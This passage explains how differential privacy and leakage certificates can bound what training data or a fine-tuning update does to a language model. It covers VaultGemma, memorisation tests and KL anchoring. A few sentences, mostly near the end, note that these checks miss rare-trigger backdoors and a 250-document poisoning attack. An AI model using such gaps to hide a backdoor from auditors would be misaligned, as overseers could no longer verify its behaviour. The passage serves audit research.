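Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. Suppose two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, differ in one record, and let $S$ be any set of possible results, such as all the models that would reveal a certain person's diagnosis. In the standard definition, which appears in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), the procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if every such $D$, $D'$ and $S$ satisfy

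$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The probabilities are over the random choices in training. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how many times more probable one record can make a result, unlike the $\varepsilon$ in the definition of inertness. The term $\delta$ is a small extra allowance, and the examples below omit it.

If both numbers were zero, no record could change the probability of any result. The developer could then replace the whole dataset one record at a time without changing those probabilities, so the model could not learn from its data. A useful guarantee therefore has to allow each record some effect.

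With $\varepsilon = 2$, including a record can multiply an outcome's probability by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. If a model trained without someone's nine-digit number would guess it one time in a billion, a model trained with it would do so at most about seven times in a billion. The limit is much looser for outcomes that were already fairly likely, since a probability of 10 percent could rise to 74 percent. In terms of f-influence, a tester who accepts a 5 percent rate of false alarms could detect the record at most 37 percent of the time.

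The guarantee is loose, but it covers several things that testing cannot. It holds for every dataset, so nobody has to retrain on every subset of the other data. It holds for every set of results, including the set of all models that misbehave after some rare trigger. It also holds after any later processing that does not use the record again. Later fine-tuning may activate a dormant effect, but it cannot raise the probability of any final result beyond the same limit. The same is true of reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, where replaying the original data can give the wrong answer.

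The weakness is groups. Removing several records means applying the definition once for each, so the factors multiply:

| Records removed together | Largest factor at $\varepsilon = 2$ | Limit on an outcome that had probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.00074 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.0055 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 485 million | No useful limit |

Even when a guarantee limits each record's effect, a fact that appears in ten records can have a large effect on the model. This allows the model to learn common knowledge, but it also means that the guarantee gives little protection against duplicates or harmless-looking facts whose effects combine.

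### Clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with a modified form of gradient descent. They shorten any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed length $C$, which is known as clipping, and then add random noise to the sum:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{b}\Big[\sum_{z \in B_t} \mathrm{clip}_C\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)\big) + \sigma C\,\xi_t\Big]$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, $\xi_t$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise relative to the clipping length.

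The model that learns the mean of 1, 3, 4 and 8 shows why both clipping and noise are necessary. When its parameter is 4, the gradients for the four numbers are 3, 1, 0 and −4, which add up to 0. Leaving out the 8 changes the sum to 4. If the developer clips the gradients to a length of 1, they become 1, 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 1, and leaving out the 8 changes the sum to 2. After clipping, leaving out any one number changes the sum by at most 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the sum would make a change of that size hard to detect.

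Clipping distorts what a model learns even without the noise. This model would settle at 3.5 instead of 4, because the 8 now has no more influence than a 5 would. Unusual examples lose the most influence, and in a language model's training data those may include the only document about an obscure subject.

### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, appears to be the largest language model publicly reported to have been pretrained with differential privacy. It has a billion parameters and used the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier Google model, Gemma 2 27B. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

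The noise was only 0.61 times the clipping length, so a sequence could shift the summed gradient by more than the noise typically would. The guarantee also relies heavily on random selection. Each step drew about 518,000 sequences from a calculated total of nearly 13 billion, so an average sequence took part in only about 4 of the 100,000 steps, and an outsider would not know which ones.

The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a short document that fills part of one sequence, the largest factor is 7.4. If seven sequences contain it, the factor is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. Someone who asks whether their medical history affected the model would need to know how often it appeared and how the software split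 it into sequences.

The guarantee made VaultGemma much less capable than a recent model of the same size. The table compares its percentage scores on three standard tests with those of Gemma 3 1B and GPT-2, which have no such guarantee.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
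| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes this as roughly the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. The large gap on factual questions makes sense, because many facts appear in only a few documents. But Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so not all of the difference is due to differential privacy. Although VaultGemma is small, it processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, counting repeats, nearly ten times as many as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did in pretraining.

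Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, a blog post about the model, that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". That is a fair description for a phone number or a password, but it overstates the guarantee for a fact that the model could partly guess anyway, where the limit is much looser. They add that where it is clear which user each piece of data came from, protecting all of a user's data together would be better.

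Protecting one record may not protect its content when the same text appears in other records. Google's team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no case where it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of these exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B. In one case VaultGemma completed a string of random-looking characters.

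This does not contradict the guarantee, which allows a factor of about 22,000 for five copies. It suggests that differential privacy gives some practical protection beyond what it guarantees, though Gemma 2 2B is twice VaultGemma's size, and larger models tend to memorise more.

Differential privacy is easier to apply to fine-tuning than to pretraining. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters with differential privacy. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presents the method as a way to stop people extracting a company's fine-tuning data. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details during pretraining.

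### Declaring what an update may change

Differential privacy cannot help an auditor who wants to know whether an update for billing questions changed a model's medical advice. The update may have used thousands of examples, far too many for a useful limit on their combined effect. The developer also wants the update to have a large effect, but only on billing questions, and differential privacy limits the effect on all of the model's behaviour.

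The EU's AI Act already has rules for changes that a developer declares in advance. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

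The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended another part of Article 43 in July 2026 but did not change this exception. The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks manufacturers to describe the modifications they plan, how they will develop and validate them, and what impact the modifications will have. After the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each modification in it.

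Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, argue that such rules presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer said it would. Article 43 sets no test for this. They propose one that compares the old and new models without needing to know the right answers.

Before training, the developer declares a region of inputs, such as all billing questions, and publishes a commitment to the description so that nobody can alter it later. After training, both models answer the same prompts. The leakage is the share of prompts outside the region on which their decisions differ:

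$$\lambda = \Pr\big[\,d_{\text{old}}(x) \ne d_{\text{new}}(x) \;\big|\; x \notin E\,\big]$$

Here $E$ is the declared region, $x$ is a prompt drawn from the system's normal traffic, and $d$ is a model's decision. Improvements outside the region also count as leakage, because the test measures where the update acted, not whether it helped.

The developer has to declare the region before seeing which decisions changed. Otherwise they could declare exactly those decisions and report no leakage. The region also has to be fairly small, since declaring every possible prompt would make the leakage zero by definition.

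Limiting the total number of changed decisions would work less well than limiting leakage. One of Usama and Qadir's updates had a region containing 8.9 percent of the traffic and changed 23.7 percent of the decisions there. Those changes make up 2.1 percent of all decisions, so the update would fail a 2 percent limit on total change even with no leakage.

### A test that can stop at any time

Ordinary confidence limits become unreliable when an auditor stops testing as soon as the evidence looks good enough. Usama and Qadir simulated an auditor who recalculated an ordinary 95 percent limit after every five prompts and stopped once it fell to 2 percent. The auditor wrongly certified 33 percent of updates whose true leakage was 2 percent, although the intended error rate was 5 percent.

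Their test stays valid however often the auditor looks. Suppose that $k$ of the first $n$ decisions outside the region have changed. For each possible leakage rate $p$, the auditor calculates

$$M_n(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 q^k (1-q)^{n-k}\,dq}{p^k (1-p)^{n-k}}$$

The denominator of $M_n(p)$ is the probability of the observed results if the leakage rate is $p$, and the numerator is the average of that probability over all rates from 0 to 1. If the leakage rate really is $p$, then $M_n(p)$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with \$1 and makes only fair bets, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore rule out every rate for which $M_n(p)$ has reached 20, and can certify the update once all rates above 2 percent are ruled out.

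If no decision changes, the formula becomes $1/\big((n+1)(1-p)^n\big)$. At $p = 0.02$ this reaches 20 after 451 prompts, so the auditor needs that many to certify an update with no leakage. The same calculation gives a valid upper limit at any level, not just 2 percent, but one designed only for 2 percent would need fewer prompts.

An auditor who fixes the 2 percent limit in advance can use a more specialised test. It compares the results only with what a leakage of 2 percent would produce, and puts half of its initial stake on there being no leakage. This test needs 172 prompts. Usama and Qadir prove that no valid test can reliably certify an update with no leakage using fewer than 149 prompts on average, the same number that the fixed-sample formula gives for zero changes. Being able to stop early therefore adds only 23 prompts.

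Updates with some leakage need more prompts. The table gives the median number needed to certify a 2 percent limit in simulations that checked the results after every five prompts.

| True leakage | Valid for any limit | Limit fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 455 | 175 |
| 0.5% | 910 | 385 |
| 1% | 2,340 | 1,070 |
| 1.5% | 10,350 | 5,310 |

All of this is cheap compared with retraining, because each prompt requires only one answer from each model.

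### How far updates spread

The test is useful only if real updates can pass it, and ordinary ones did badly. Usama and Qadir tested mainly Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, taking the option with the highest probability as the model's decision. Even without an update, processing the prompts in different batches changed 0.7 percent of Qwen's decisions and 0.95 percent of Llama's, because of rounding.

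They fine-tuned each model with three narrow LoRA updates, one each for answering medical questions, answering legal questions, and filing science and technology news under business. Only about 7 to 36 percent of the decisions these updates changed were inside the declared region. The medical update to Qwen, for example, changed 22.1 percent of its answers to medical questions and 9.9 percent of its answers to everything else.

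Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed this. Outside medicine, 7.7 percent of the Qwen model's answers switched between right and wrong, but the switches nearly cancelled out and accuracy rose by 1.1 points. A company that compared only the scores before and after would have concluded that the update was harmless elsewhere, or even slightly helpful. Ten public versions of the two models, which other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as medical reasoning and Italian, showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning changed 6 to 14 percent of their decisions but moved accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

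The policy update leaked most, at 21.8 percent for Qwen and 30.5 percent for Llama. This was partly because the training data accidentally always listed business as option C and science and technology as option D, so the models learned to favour the letter C. More than 80 percent of the changed decisions outside the region moved to C. Shuffling the options during training reduced the leakage to 7.9 and 11.4 percent, still about ten times what re-batching causes.

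Checking the subjects closest to the update did not work as a way to find the leakage. A language model's scores for how well each prompt fitted the update's stated purpose were about as good as chance at predicting which decisions outside the region would change. Similarity to the training data did no better. For the medical and legal updates, a much better predictor was how close the old model had been to choosing a different answer.

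Leakage also closely followed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models outside the region. This measures how far the new model's probabilities $p_1$ have moved from the old model's $p_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_i p_0(i)\,\log\frac{p_0(i)}{p_1(i)}$$

Across 256 trained versions of six models, the rank correlation between leakage and average divergence was 0.94. Part of the reason is mathematical, since a decision can change only if the divergence on that prompt is at least $g^2/2$, where $g$ is the probability gap between the old model's two most probable options. A gap of 30 percentage points requires a divergence of at least 0.045, while a gap of 2 points requires only 0.0002. Even a small divergence across prompts can therefore change many decisions that were nearly tied.

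### Anchoring the new model to the old one

Since leakage follows divergence, Usama and Qadir trained the updates to keep the divergence small. Their method, anchoring, adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The average is over ordinary prompts from before the update, which don't need known correct answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Earlier work has also trained new models to agree with old ones. The table shows the penalty's effect on leakage with $\beta = 1$. The gain is measured in percentage points of accuracy for the medical and legal updates, and in percentage points of news articles refiled for the policy.

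| Update | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, anchored | Gain, ordinary | Gain, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 | 83.9 |

None of the ordinary updates passed a 5 percent limit. With the better of several penalty strengths, all six anchored updates passed it after 200 to 1,750 prompts, and the policy update to Qwen passed a 2 percent limit after 2,325 prompts. The results also held when the researchers retrained the models with new seeds and tested them on nearly 12,000 questions set aside until the end. Anchored updates to a 72-billion-parameter model passed the 5 percent limit too.

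Other common remedies worked less well. Lower learning rates, shorter training and mixing in the old model's answers left too much leakage. Scaling the policy update down to a quarter of its size reduced the gain in refiled articles from about 83 points to between 36 and 45, and still left leakage of at least 4.4 percent. A KL penalty on the training prompts, instead of on ordinary ones, passed only when it was strong enough to remove nearly all of the policy change.

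On a larger set of medical questions, anchoring reduced Qwen's gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, anchoring worked only at a very low learning rate. On a third model, Mistral 7B, it mostly failed to bring leakage low enough.

The anchoring prompts also have to resemble the traffic in format. Usama and Qadir used reinforcement learning to improve a small Qwen model at mathematics. The update changed only 3.4 percent of multiple-choice decisions outside mathematics, but it changed the substance of 36.3 percent of short written answers to factual questions. Anchoring on multiple-choice prompts reduced the share of written answers that changed only to 29.4 percent, while adding prompts with written answers reduced it to 12.3 percent. An update can therefore pass a test in one format and still have a large effect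 in another.

### What a leakage certificate misses

The limit is an average, so it can hide a subgroup that an update has completely changed. Usama and Qadir taught the models 400 false facts and tested them on similar statements about other people and things, which were outside the declared region. For the anchored update to Qwen, overall leakage was only 5.3 percent, but about 90 percent of the answers in that subgroup changed. Usama and Qadir recommend testing important subgroups separately. For the billing update, an auditor would need at least 172 medical prompts to certify a 2 percent limit on medical advice. If 1 percent of the traffic is medical, that means collecting about 17,000 prompts or searching for medical ones. Like any test on random prompts, this one is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

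Because of rounding noise, no update can pass a limit set below the rate at which the old model's own answers change between runs, which was 0.4 to 1.2 percent for multiple-choice decisions. The problem is much worse for open-ended chat, where one changed word can alter everything that follows. Usama and Qadir generated answers to 2,000 chat prompts and had another language model judge whether the substance had changed. Re-batching alone, with no update to the model, was judged to change 21.4 percent of Qwen's answers and 11.4 percent of Llama's.

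The six ordinary updates changed 40 to 51 percent of the chat answers. The anchored updates changed 23 to 40 percent, and on Qwen several were hardly distinguishable from a tiny random change to the parameters. None could meet a limit of 5 or even 10 percent. Software that gives identical results regardless of the batch would remove much of the noise, but a tiny parameter change would still alter many long answers. The judge may also add errors, since nobody checked its verdicts against human ones.

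Each certificate covers only one update. If the final model's decision differs from the original's on a prompt outside every declared region, at least one update must have changed it. The total drift on such prompts is therefore at most the sum of the changes that each update made outside its own region. With twenty updates limited to 5 percent each, the limit on total drift is 100 percent, which doesn't rule out any amount of drift.

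Actual drift can be much smaller than this sum. After four anchored updates in a row, it was 4.3 percent for Qwen and 5.8 percent for Llama, while the certified sums were 12.0 and 17.6 percent. Comparing the last model directly with the first gave limits of 5.2 and 6.8 percent. A developer who plans many updates should therefore keep the original model and test against it.

### What each guarantee covers

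| | Differential privacy | Leakage certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Any one record, or a very small group | The whole update |
| Outputs | All outputs, on any prompt | Decisions of the kind tested, on average, outside the declared region |
| Runs | The training procedure, over all its random choices | The two models tested |
| Later training | Any that does not use the record again | None, so each new update needs its own test |
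| Form of the limit | A factor on probabilities, such as 7.4 | A share of decisions, such as 5 percent |
| Main cost | A less capable model | Hundreds or thousands of prompts, and usually anchoring |

Differential privacy suits the person who asks about their medical records, provided the records fill only one or two sequences and the developer chose this method before training. That person must also trust that the developer clipped the gradients and added the noise, because checking this would require a proof of training. The leakage test suits the auditor of the billing update, who can run it on any two models without knowing how the developer trained them. But it cannot show which examples caused the changes it finds, or that retraining with another seed would give the same result.

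A developer could fine-tune with differential privacy and then test the new model for leakage, but even together these would not rule out the attack with 250 poisoned documents. Differential privacy cannot limit the combined effect of that many records, and the trigger is too rare to appear in a sample of normal traffic.
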